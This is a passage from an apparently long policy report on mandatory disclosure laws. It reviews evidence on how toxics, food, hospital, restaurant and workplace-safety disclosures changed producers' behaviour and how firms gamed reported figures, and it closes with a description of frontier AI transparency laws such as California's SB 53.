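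Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, explains why the two purposes need different tests. A static disclosure helps buyers choose among the products already on sale, and a dynamic one gives sellers a reason to improve them. Call a product's true safety *s* and the buyer's estimate of it *r*. Static disclosure succeeds when it moves *r* closer to *s*. A seller's incentive depends instead on how much the estimate changes when the product does:

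∂r/∂s = change in the buyer's estimate ÷ change in true safety

If this equals 1, the seller gets full credit for an improvement. If it equals 0, the seller gets none.

Suppose every kitchen in a city deserves a score of 70 and diners correctly assume this. The diners are perfectly informed, since *r* equals *s*. But if they would still assume 70 after one owner cleaned up to 90, no owner has a commercial reason to clean. A grade card gives owners that reason, even though diners would have learned nothing new from it on its first day. Surveys of what consumers know measure the gap between *r* and *s*, so they can't show whether a disclosure gives sellers a reason to improve.

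Craswell says he agrees with roughly 85 percent of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique, including the claim that legislatures use disclosure too often. He objects that they never define success, and that they generalise from a non-random sample that omits some successes they knew about. *Disclosure as Distribution*, another reply, also faults them for ignoring dynamic benefits.

But his model doesn't explain how a disclosure that nobody notices could change what sellers do. The seller's incentive still comes from buyers, so ∂r/∂s is zero if they never see the figure. A disclosure that buyers don't read can work only if someone else reacts to it, or if managers expect that someone will. The water reports are the best evidence here that this happens.

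Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider one way disclosure could change what producers do, by which a few expert readers force sellers to treat everyone better. They reply that such readers are scarce and that firms can satisfy them separately. The cable company Comcast, for instance, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they found the relevant paragraph and objected within 30 days, so only the few careful readers benefited.

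That reply works for contract terms, which a firm can vary from one customer to the next, but not for a physical product or a shared hazard. A refinery can't release less benzene over the neighbours who have read the inventory, and a baker doesn't make separate cookies for people who read labels. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that expert readers can help everyone where firms can't tell those readers from the rest. All three famous cases meet that condition. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also grant that the Los Angeles cards seem to have led restaurants to improve their hygiene, and describe nutrition labelling as relatively successful.

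Bubb reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks the critique is right about disclosures that require careful thought, but that others work by attracting attention. The Starbucks customers changed their orders without learning the numbers. He also cites an estimate that graphic warnings on Canadian cigarette packets reduced smoking by 12 to 20 percent. He therefore recommends testing each disclosure individually, with no presumption for or against disclosure in general.

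Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem to have shown that laws which expect people to study complicated terms usually disappoint, but not that laws which work through producers do, because they examined hardly any. The credit card study is an exception, and it counts against the idea that publishing a price or a term reliably makes sellers improve it.

### What separates the laws that moved producers

The cost to producers of changing what they do is the better guide to which disclosure laws worked. Whether people read the disclosures or were free to switch producers doesn't distinguish the laws that worked from those that failed. Food makers in Chile changed some kinds of food much more than others, apparently because some recipes were cheaper to change. Water suppliers could improve how they treated their water. By contrast, an employer that announces a closure has usually made its decision, and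 a surgeon who describes the risks of an operation can't remove most of them.

It also matters whether an improvement is easy to see in the disclosure. A restaurant that cleans up can move from a B to an A, a cracker's label can go from 2 g of trans fat to 0 g, and a water supplier can report a year without violations. By contrast, Bubb repeats Ben-Shahar and Schneider's count of 49 disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage closing, so a lender that lowered one fee would have changed a line in one of them.

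Finally, the published fact has to look like a failing. A C grade in a restaurant window, a warning on a packet and a breach of a health standard all look like failings, but an interest rate or an arbitration clause usually does not. The law does not have to label the fact as a failing. The toxics inventory listed pounds of chemicals without setting a limit for how many were too many, and journalists used the figures to rank the worst polluters.

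These conditions come from about a dozen laws whose results were already known, so they may fit those laws partly by luck. A fair test would apply them to new laws before the results were known. It would also have to include the hundreds of ordinary, little-known mandates, such as those for pawnshops and dog breeders.

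## If consumers did not force the change, what did?

Drinking-water suppliers cut their violations even though their customers had no other supplier, and food makers removed trans fat even though few shoppers seem to have changed brands. Investors, neighbours, campaigners, regulators, rivals or workers might have pushed them, or managers might have acted because they saw their own figures. These explanations are hard to separate because publication gives everyone the figures at once. The most useful studies compare a group that got something with a similar group that did not.

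The evidence is strongest for fear of bad publicity, which seems to have changed what managers did in hospitals and other workplaces. Investors probably matter for publicly traded companies. The evidence is weaker for neighbours, campaigners and the threat of regulation, and the role of rivals' advertising is mostly inferred.

### Investors

EPA first published the toxics data in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) measured companies' abnormal stock returns on the day of publication, meaning the difference between their actual returns and those expected given the movement of the whole market. Companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value. Publicly held companies accounted for nearly three quarters of the reported releases, so shareholder pressure could in principle affect most of the pollution.

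*Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information* (Harrison and Antweiler, 1999) reports that the loss was smaller where investors already had reason to know that a company polluted. These companies included those linked to several of the contaminated sites covered by Superfund, the federal clean-up law. One would expect this pattern if investors were reacting to news.

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industry. Pressure from shareholders could explain this, but these companies might have cut just as much if their shares had not moved. A company with surprisingly high figures would probably have lost the most on the stock market, and it would also have had the most cheap cuts available and the most attention from inspectors.

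Investors did not react consistently either. Bui found no reliable reaction in oil companies' share prices, and *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) reports that reactions varied by industry.

Shareholders may dislike pollution, or they may expect it to cost the company money through lawsuits, new rules or lost customers. Harrison and Antweiler cite a finding that share prices fell when companies announced spending on pollution-control equipment. Investors who only wanted cleaner companies would have welcomed that news, so the fall suggests shareholders were worried about regulation and liability.

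Mine safety disclosure is a better test of investor pressure. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which mainly reformed financial regulation, also requires mine owners registered with the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public elsewhere, so the law only put them in front of people who read financial reports.

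Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners were not. They associate the new requirement with a fall of about 11 percent in both safety citations and injuries. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports 151 registered owners and a 13 percent fall in injuries. Christensen and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that productivity declined, as one would expect if mines had slowed down to work more safely, but not if managers had merely recorded fewer injuries.

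Investors did respond to the reports. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39 percent of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, one of the most serious findings a mine inspector can make.

Companies choose whether to sell shares to the public, so the comparison is not random. Anything else that made registered companies more careful in the same years would look like an effect of the law. The requirement may have worked through managers as well as investors. An executive who had never looked up a mine's safety record now had to approve a financial report that contained it.

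### Neighbours and campaigners

House prices can show whether people near a plant noticed the toxics figures. Figures for power stations, mines and several other industries newly added to the inventory were first published in 2000. Sanders (2012), in *Toxic Assets*, used this expansion because it changed what people knew about pollution without changing the pollution. He compared sale prices in more than 1,000 postal districts, some with newly reporting plants and some without.

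Prices in the quarter of affected districts with the largest newly reported releases fell by 2.8 percent relative to districts with no such plants. Prices in the quarter with the smallest releases rose by 2.1 percent, though that estimate could easily be due to chance. The fall came around March 2000, when state agencies and newspapers began to report the new figures, and prices had not recovered two years later. Many residents lived near a coal-fired power station and presumably knew that it polluted, but they seem to have underestimated how much.

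The result has two weaknesses. Technology shares crashed in the same month, although Sanders left out California and got similar results when he let the crash affect each state differently. And when he used estimated values for all homes instead of sale prices, the fall disappeared from the main comparison. It returned only when he limited the comparison to districts that already had some reported pollution.

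Earlier studies of the first toxics data found no consistent effect on house prices. One covered 231 postal districts in Massachusetts and found no effect even where many people read newspapers. In 1991 the US General Accounting Office reported that more than half the residents of three high-emission counties did not know the data were available. Sanders suggests that by 2000 the internet had made the figures easier to find. The figures were also more alarming, since the average district with newly reporting plants had about five times as much pollution disclosed as its counterpart in 1989.

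A fall in house prices would not be enough to show that house prices pushed plants to change. A plant doesn't own the houses around it, so it loses nothing when their value falls unless the owners complain, sue or vote. The Massachusetts researchers also examined the plants, and found that the decline in reported releases did not seem related to house prices or to the neighbourhood's influence.

Organised campaigners can put more pressure on a plant than scattered homeowners can. In EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Kraft, Abel and Stephan compared the releases that 11,353 plants reported for 1991 and 1997. For each of 40 states, they calculated the ratio of plants that had cut their releases to plants that had increased them. The strongest predictor of a high ratio was the number of conservation-group members per 1,000 people.

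Kraft and colleagues suggest that campaigners may have pressed companies to cut releases, or that companies may have cut them early to avoid a campaign. A third possibility is that states with many conservationists have different industries and stricter officials. The analysis adjusts for some state policies, but 40 states are too few to rule this out.

### Managers who see their own figures

Having to report a figure can make managers pay attention to it. Some chief executives said this happened with their companies' toxic releases. If this were the main way disclosure works, a confidential report would work as well as a public one. Researchers tested this on hospitals in Wisconsin.

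In autumn 2001 a group of employers in the Madison area published ratings of 24 hospitals. For each type of care, the report showed whether a hospital had fewer deaths and complications than expected, about as many, or more. It listed the best hospitals first, and the local newspaper carried it as an insert. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) randomly assigned Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. They surveyed the hospitals about nine months later. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) compared the ratings again after two years.

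| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to improve maternity care (out of 7) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Steps to improve cardiac care (out of 4) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with a poor maternity rating at the start | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Share of these still rated poor after two years | 1 in 8 | Two thirds | Almost two thirds |

Some poorly rated hospitals would have improved anyway, but that applies to all three groups, so it can't explain why the public group did so much better. The three groups also put similar effort into areas that the report did not cover, such as pain control and preventing falls, and the public group's extra work went into the types of care that the report did cover.

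The private reports seem to have done little for the worst hospitals, since nearly the same proportion remained poor as in the group that received no report.

The case for publicity is weaker than it looks in the table. The 24 hospitals in the public report were those in the employers' area, not a random selection, though they resembled the others before the report. Eight poorly rated hospitals is a very small number. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and the precision of the scores, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount. Both improved more than the group without reports.

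The gap between public and private reports reappeared when the researchers left out one large hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating fell. But excluding a hospital after seeing its result is a poor way to establish an effect. Private reports therefore probably help somewhat, and making them public probably adds to the effect among the worst performers, though by an uncertain amount.

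The toxics inventory allows a rougher comparison between the effect of managers seeing a figure and the effect of others seeing it. Plants report their releases and their total production waste, including what they recycle or treat. Managers see both numbers, but journalists and campaigners mostly watch releases. Kraft and colleagues found that in an average state 134 plants cut their releases and 99 increased them, while 119 cut their total waste and 126 increased it. If seeing a number were enough to make managers reduce it, more plants should have cut their total waste. However, pollution rules also apply mainly to releases, so they could also explain the difference.

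### Employers who feared being next

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever it fined an employer more than a set amount. The cutoff was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). OSHA announced the policy only to its own staff, so other employers learned about it when they saw a local company in the news.

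*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to measure how these other employers reacted. Employers fined just over the cutoff are much like those fined just under it, but are more likely to be the subject of a press release. The paper therefore used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing later inspections of workplaces near employers just over the cutoff with inspections of workplaces near employers just under it, within the same industry.

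OSHA did not follow its rule strictly. A fine just over the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Within 5 km, inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near employers fined just over the cutoff. To get the effect of an actual press release, Johnson in effect divided the second number by the first:

0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

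This is a fall of 73 percent from the average of 2.3 violations. The margin of error for the fall runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 violations, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The effect within 50 km was 0.66 violations and showed no clear sign of fading over three years. Johnson (2017), in *Three Essays on Nonwage Compensation*, reports that serious accidents fell too.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, because a release can influence many workplaces at once. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020) quotes him as counting about 311 later inspections in the same industry within 31 miles.

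This is the strongest evidence that publicity changes what firms do, because the release contained nothing about the employers who improved. They can't have learned anything about their own safety record from it. But they may have learned something about OSHA, such as which violations it punishes or how large its fines are.

Johnson checked whether employers fixed only the kinds of violation that had got their neighbour into trouble. Those violations fell by 0.22 per inspection, and all other violations fell by the same amount, so employers evidently did more than respond to OSHA's priorities. But the first kind was rarer to begin with, so it fell by about 25 percent and the rest by 15 percent. Employers may therefore have learned something about OSHA's priorities too.

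The effect depended heavily on unions. In counties where unions were relatively strong, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 km. Where unions were weak, it made no difference. Johnson found a similar contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay union fees. He infers that employers improved safety because they feared costly demands from their workers. Strong unions may also have made employers more afraid of inspectors, because workers can complain to OSHA, which prioritizes workplaces with complaints for inspection.

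Workers may be less important where the hazard mainly affects other people. Harrison and Antweiler found little evidence that unionised workers pressed Canadian factories to pollute less.

Naming offenders doesn't always work, either. In 2011 the US Department of Education began publishing lists of the colleges whose prices had risen most. Baker's *Name and Shame* compared colleges just inside the worst 5 percent with those just outside, and found that listing had no consistent effect on affordability or enrolment. The comparison would miss any effect the list had on both groups, and colleges that narrowly avoided it may have been just as worried about it. But the named colleges seem to have felt little need to respond.

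### Fear of stricter regulation

A firm may clean up because poor disclosed figures could lead officials to write new rules. Canada's experience shows how easily this effect can be confused with that of existing rules. Canada created its own public inventory of toxic releases in 1993, and by 1998 reported on-site releases had fallen by 30 percent.

Harrison and Antweiler traced most of that fall to ordinary regulation. About half the reduction among plants that reported in both years came from a single paint-pigment factory in Quebec, which changed its process after federal and provincial authorities took action against it. Pulp and paper mills, which faced new national rules, made many of the other large cuts. Excluding that factory and the mills, releases rose by 7 percent.

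They then tested whether the threat of regulation had an effect. The Canadian government had formally declared some chemicals toxic, which allowed it to regulate them, but had not yet done so. Plants where these chemicals made up more than a tenth of releases should have felt the threat most. These plants reduced the toxicity of their releases considerably less than comparable plants that already faced regulation.

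The threat may have been weaker in Canada than elsewhere, because regulators there have historically preferred negotiation to lawsuits. Harrison and Antweiler cite American research that found expected air-pollution rules and liability for contaminated sites were among the strongest influences on companies' releases of the chemicals in the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme.

But a company can fear a rule that Congress has already ordered, whether or not its emissions are public. Crediting disclosure would require evidence that publishing the figures made regulation more likely. Another study they cite found that American plants with larger reported releases received more inspections, but inspectors may have been watching those plants already. Fear of regulation is therefore a plausible reason for cuts in toxic releases, but how much of that fear came from disclosure remains unmeasured.

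### Rivals' advertising

A disclosure law can also help a firm advertise against its competitors. A cracker maker's claim of "no trans fat" is easier to believe when every packet lists trans fat in the same format, and a rival whose packet lists 2 g can't credibly claim the same. Frito-Lay and Monsanto seem to have understood this, since they had asked for trans fat to have its own line on the label.

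This shows that companies saw an advantage in being first, but not that their advertising made others follow. Margarines advertised as free of trans fat never took much of the market. Convincing evidence would have to show that makers changed their recipes sooner when a direct competitor had begun to advertise, and the trans fat studies did not examine this.

### Customers who might leave

Fear of losing customers can lead a producer to change its product even if sales stay flat. Suppose a biscuit maker could replace its trans fat for $1 million and expects a bad label to cost it $5 million in profit. It changes the recipe, and its customers stay. If they had been unable to read the label or buy another brand, the maker would have had no reason to fear losing them and might not have spent the $1 million.

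Companies seem to act on such expectations. Harrison and Antweiler cite two studies in which firms that sold consumer products were more likely than others to join the 33/50 programme. This suggests that these firms cared more about their image, though joining does not show that they polluted less. Harrison and Antweiler also cite an international survey that found environmental labels had no significant impact on the market, so some firms may have been preparing for a reaction that rarely comes.

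Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, who study the psychology of disclosure, argue that disclosers overestimate how closely people are watching them. In the biscuit example, a bad label might have cost the maker only $500,000. The maker would then have spent $1 million to avoid a $500,000 loss, and the public would have gained from the mistake. This overestimate would explain how a disclosure that almost nobody reads can still change a product.

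If the argument is right, the effect should weaken as firms learn from experience. Once a maker has left its recipe alone and kept its customers, its competitors have less reason to worry. Trans fat partly fits this, since progress had nearly stopped by 2011, but the remaining recipes may have been the hardest to change. The effect of OSHA's press releases, however, lasted at least three years.

The Wisconsin study comes close to the best test of the argument, which is to compare what managers expect with what then happens. Managers at the publicly rated hospitals expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share, and they were right on both counts. Surveys showed that local people's opinions of the hospitals had shifted to match the ratings, but Hibbard and colleagues found no movement of patients towards better hospitals in 2,234 hospital stays. The managers had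 not overestimated their audience, yet they worked on their maternity care anyway, so they must have cared about their reputation for some reason other than an immediate loss of patients.

Hibbard and colleagues point out that a hospital with a damaged reputation may still lose referrals later or have trouble recruiting doctors and nurses. Pressure from investors or campaigners can also depend on consumers. An investor may sell shares in a food company because shoppers might avoid its products, and a campaigner's threat to publicise a bad figure is more effective if shoppers might listen. Evidence that investors or campaigners made a company change therefore doesn't show that consumers were irrelevant.

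But disclosure can work without any threat from consumers. Employers near a publicised OSHA violator improved only where workers had some power, regardless of who their customers were. Mine owners had reason to worry about their share price even if coal buyers never asked about injuries. Drinking-water suppliers were not at risk of losing customers, and it is still unclear whose reaction they feared.

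## When did firms improve the figure and not the hazard?

A manager who fears a bad figure can reduce the hazard or change what goes into the figure, and the second is often cheaper. A paper reduction is a fall in the reported figure with no matching fall in the hazard. Firms have achieved this by changing their estimation methods, falling just below the reporting threshold, and turning away cases that would worsen their results. Officials who award grades have also sometimes raised them without a matching fall in the hazard.

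The data rarely show whether anyone meant to mislead, because a plant can report the same false improvement whether it adopted a better estimating method in good faith or chose the method that gave the lowest figure.

### New estimates and new definitions

Plants could change how they estimated their Toxics Release Inventory figures without notice, according to *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*. In *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), Natan and Miller used a telephone survey to find out why plants' figures had fallen. They found that paper changes accounted for half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994, according to Graham and Miller's *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (2001).

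Suppose a plant recovers 100,000 pounds of solvent a year and reports it as on-site recycling. The next year it decides that the recovery equipment is part of the production process. The recovery then counts as "in-process recovery", a term EPA's instructions did not define, and the plant doesn't have to report it. The plant's reported waste falls by 100,000 pounds although nothing in the factory has changed.

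The finding concerns waste, most of which plants recycle or treat, and the survey concentrated on plants with large reported changes, where reclassification is most likely to turn up. It therefore doesn't show that half of the fall in toxic releases was false. But a manager interviewed by telephone would presumably rather claim a real improvement than admit to one that existed only on paper, so the true share of paper changes among those plants may have been higher.

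A new estimation method can also raise a reported figure when actual emissions haven't changed. For 1994, the pulp and paper industry's trade association introduced new ways of estimating methanol emissions, and some mills' reported figures rose as much as tenfold. Those mills had probably been underreporting for years without knowing it.

Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked plants' reported air emissions against the concentrations that EPA's monitors measured. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops in concentrations.

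That is a warning sign, but monitors pick up pollution from every source. EPA estimated in 1998 that manufacturers and other large sources produced 24 percent of toxic air pollution, while vehicles produced 41 percent and small businesses and other scattered sources produced the rest. If every large source had actually halved its emissions, the national total would have fallen by only 12 percent. A monitor beside a busy road might barely register a real cut in emissions at a nearby factory.

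A change in regulators' definitions can also lower the reported figure without reducing the hazard. EPA announced a fall in toxic pollution for 2004, but the decline came mainly from a change in the reporting standards for mines, which lowered the mining figure by 14 percent. Without that change, the total would have risen slightly, according to OMB Watch's *EPA Releases 2004 Toxic Release Inventory, Draws Questionable Conclusions*.

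### Plants that dropped below the threshold

A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and 9,900 the next drops below the inventory's reporting threshold, so its reported releases can fall to zero while its real releases hardly change. Anyone who adds up the public figures will count the unreported releases as eliminated.

The federal data don't show why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical, but the Massachusetts form has an optional question about this. The state's 1989 law also requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use, as well as how much they release. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) uses these records to estimate how much of the state's apparent improvement the reporting thresholds could explain. A 2004 draft, which EPA published under Bennear's earlier name, Lori Snyder, explains the method in detail.

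Between 1990 and 1999, plants stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times. In 1,271 of those cases, they answered an optional question about why. Two thirds of those answers (844) said the plant was still using the chemical, but in an amount below the reporting threshold. Only 60 said the plant had eliminated the chemical without a substitute. For plants that gave no answer, Bennear predicted the reason from their industry, the year, their releases and how close they had been to the threshold.

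She then recalculated the state's trend under three assumptions about the releases that had dropped out of view.

| Assumed releases after a plant fell below the threshold | Fall in on-site releases, 1990–99 | Fall in on-site and off-site releases, 1991–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 75.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrinking at the average rate for reporting plants | 68.2% | 36.4% |
| Unchanged from the last report | 43.1% | 30.9% |

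The published paper's main estimate, that thresholds may explain up to 40 percent of the decline, is a worst case that comes from comparing the first row with the last. Under the middle assumption, thresholds explain about a tenth of the decline in on-site releases, but about a third of the decline when waste sent elsewhere is included. When Bennear counted only plants that had said they were below the threshold, the worst case fell to between 15 and 17 percent.

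The worst case is more plausible than it looks. In 287 cases, a plant fell below the reporting threshold for a chemical and later began reporting it again. Its releases were then 796 pounds higher, on average, than in the last report before it stopped. But these plants had gone back to using more of the chemical, so they are a poor guide to plants that stayed below the threshold.

Bennear also found that plants close to the reporting threshold were more likely to fall below it. This could reflect deliberate avoidance, but ordinary changes in production would also move some plants below the threshold. Using less of a toxic chemical may also reduce the hazard, since workers handle less of it and less can spill.

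The effect on rankings was worse than on trends. Bennear sorted plants into four equal groups by their reported releases. Under the worst-case assumption, 45 percent of plants were in the wrong group, including two thirds of those in the cleanest group and a quarter of those in the dirtiest. The public figures were therefore much more reliable for identifying bad plants than good ones.

### Zero grams that add up

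The American trans fat label has a threshold of its own, because a food with less than half a gram per serving counts as having none. Take a cracker with 0.4 g per serving:

5 servings × 0.4 g = 2.0 g of trans fat, from food labelled 0 g

That is about as much as in one serving of the supermarket foods that still declared trans fat in 2011.

The rule gave makers a reason to cut trans fat to just under half a gram and little reason to go further. We can put a ceiling on how much this flattered the average in Otite and colleagues' survey. If all 73 of the "zero" foods that still listed hydrogenated oil contained almost half a gram, the average across the 270 foods would rise by 0.14 g. The 49 percent fall that the researchers reported would then be about 42 percent. Rounding therefore hid a modest part of what remained, though it mattered more to someone who ate several of these foods every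 day. (A baker who switched to palm oil also improved the trans fat line by more than the cookie.)

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

A hospital's death rate depends on both who its patients are and how well it treats them. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 1 percent risk of dying in surgery, and 20 are very ill and have a 10 percent risk. The surgeon's expected death rate is 2.8 percent.

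Now suppose the surgeon turns away ten of the very ill patients, who have a 15 percent risk of dying without the operation. The surgeon can expect 1.8 deaths among the 90 who remain, so the published rate falls to 2 percent. But another 1.5 deaths are expected among the ten refused patients, so total expected deaths rise from 2.8 to 3.3.

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Dranove and colleagues studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using national data on elderly patients. According to Ho and colleagues, the paper concluded that the report cards made society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

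Recorded death rates after bypass surgery fell in New York once the state began publishing report cards. Defenders of the report cards credit better surgery, but turning away the sickest patients would also lower the rate. States adjust the published rates for how ill patients were, which should remove the reason to refuse the sickest. But the adjustment works only to the extent that the records capture what a surgeon can see at the bedside, and surgeons may not trust it.

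A better test is to track everyone with heart disease, including those who never have the operation. Dranove and colleagues had the data to do this, so their conclusion is more persuasive than one based on a falling death rate among surgical patients. But their study covers only the first few years and uses other states to estimate what would have happened without the report cards. Patient selection and better surgery could also have occurred together, perhaps at different hospitals.

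### Inspectors who graded leniently or inconsistently

Restaurant grades depend on inspectors, who can raise a grade even when the kitchen is no cleaner. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, mainly San Diego and New York, and found a different fault in each.

San Diego County's problem was lenient grading. In November 2011, all but eight of its 8,941 graded restaurants had an A, and none had a C. An A required 90 points out of 100. Across all the food businesses that inspectors scored, 703 had exactly 90 points and only two had 89.

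Leniency by inspectors probably explains most of the gap between 89 and 90. Some owners may have cleaned just enough to reach 90, but it seems unlikely that so many could have aimed so precisely. Inspectors had discretion over whether to record a fault and often over how many points to deduct. One told a newspaper in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but that he or she would usually warn the owner at that point. Restaurants could also pay $142 an hour for a new inspection. Among those that scored below 90, half were back above it within a week and nearly a quarter within a day, but these repeat visits were too few to explain the gap.

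New York's grades varied more than San Diego's, but a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its cleanliness later on. Diners need that prediction because the inspection may have taken place months before their meal. San Diego's numerical scores were more consistent from one inspection to the next, even though its letter grades were nearly useless. Ho's main explanation is that New York's inspection rules were more complicated, so different inspectors applied them differently.

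Grading also led inspectors to spend more time settling the grades of lower-risk restaurants and less time at the most dangerous ones, a shift the grades did not show. Ho found no discernible fall in food-borne illness, but New York had been grading for only about two years and illness counts are noisy, so he could have missed a small benefit. Inspectors there eventually recorded fewer violations after grading began, but inconsistent scoring makes it hard to tell how much cleaner the kitchens became.

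An authority can raise many restaurants' grades at once by lowering the score required for an A, as Louisville, Kentucky, did in 2011. At the end of 2010, a restaurant there needed 93 points. The city lowered the requirement to 90 in January and to 85 in September, so a restaurant that scored 86 all year would have gained an A in September without changing anything.

### How often anyone checks a nutrition label

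American food makers supply the numbers on their own nutrition labels, and the government rarely tests them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the FDA took random samples in 1994, 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

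The 48 percent figure is old and covers only two vitamins, so it doesn't show how accurate the fat or calorie figures were then or are now. More seriously, the agencies stopped collecting the evidence that would show whether labels had improved.

Private lawsuits fill only part of the gap. Consumers can't sue under federal law over a false label, though a competitor can if the falsehood harms its business. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over its marketing of a pomegranate drink. Consumer groups can sue under state laws such as California's, but Shen and colleagues find that these cases are expensive and have had little effect on the reliability of labels overall.

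Rivals have the most reason to test a figure that helps sell the product. Fewer companies would gain from proving that a competitor's cereal contained less vitamin A than its label stated. Trans fat was a special case because anyone could roughly check the labeled amount against the ingredient list, and researchers could measure the fat in people's blood.

### How much of the improvement survives

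Gaming usually accounts for only part of an improvement. In Massachusetts, on-site toxic releases fell by 43 percent even assuming that plants made no further cuts after dropping below the threshold. Half of the waste reductions in the telephone survey were real. The exception is a grade like San Diego's, which can lose nearly all its meaning because there are only three grades and almost everyone gets the top one.

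Independent measurement, such as the blood tests for trans fat, limits gaming most firmly. Where nobody measures the hazard directly, researchers sometimes look for signs of invented numbers. In many genuine sets of figures, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used a test based on this law and found that plants' lead reports had become more accurate. But the test has a major weakness, because plants that consistently reported half their emissions would pass. Halving every number in a set that follows Benford's law produces another set that follows it.

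EPA contacts plants about anomalies in their reports, as its *TRI Data Quality* describes, and each year it calls those with the largest changes before it publishes the data. A call can catch a misplaced decimal point, but it won't necessarily remove a reduction that exists only on paper, because the plant may have a lawful explanation.

Penalties have the same weakness. EPA can act against a plant that files a false report, but a plant that reclassifies its recycling or uses 9,900 pounds of solvent has broken no rule. None of these studies measures how much penalties reduced false reporting.

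Only a change in the rules can stop firms from gaming them legally. In 2001 EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of plants reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. Plants that had not reported lead the year before contributed 33.5 million pounds, equal to 9 percent of the old total. The old threshold had therefore left out most of the plants but a fairly small share of the lead.

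Company accounts show how long this process can take. American companies did not have to disclose which accounting methods they used until 1963, almost thirty years after Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power over accounting standards. Unannounced changes to AI developers' safety frameworks raise a similar problem. During the merger wave of the 1960s, conglomerates used the freedom they still had to report instant earnings growth by buying other companies and obscuring the full cost. Regulators responded by requiring separate figures for each product line. After share prices fell in 1969 and 1970, a new standards board with a larger professional staff replaced the old one. Three decades later, Enron and WorldCom found new ways to mislead investors, and Congress tightened the rules again.

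## What must frontier AI developers disclose, to whom, and who checks?

The older disclosure laws mostly required a number or a grade, and firms sometimes improved their score without reducing the hazard. Laws on frontier AI mostly require a developer to describe in its own words how it manages risk. California's SB 53 was the first American law of this kind and took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. Under these laws, developers publish some documents and send others to officials in confidence. Outside checks are rarer, and Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit.

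### The California Report

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

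He then convened a group of researchers, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) in June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular bill. Its near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and SB 53 was an attempt to put them into law.

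Under the approach in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because they have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the developers' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, since lawmakers may choose the wrong rules if they act too early and may leave people unprotected if they wait too long. Congress similarly expected the toxics inventory to help agencies write standards.

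Legislators removed much of the verification from SB 53 before it passed. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), they satisfied opponents by removing independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also made developers' assessments of the risks from their own internal use of AI confidential.

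### What California developers publish

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The state's technology department must advise by January 2027 whether these definitions need updating. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

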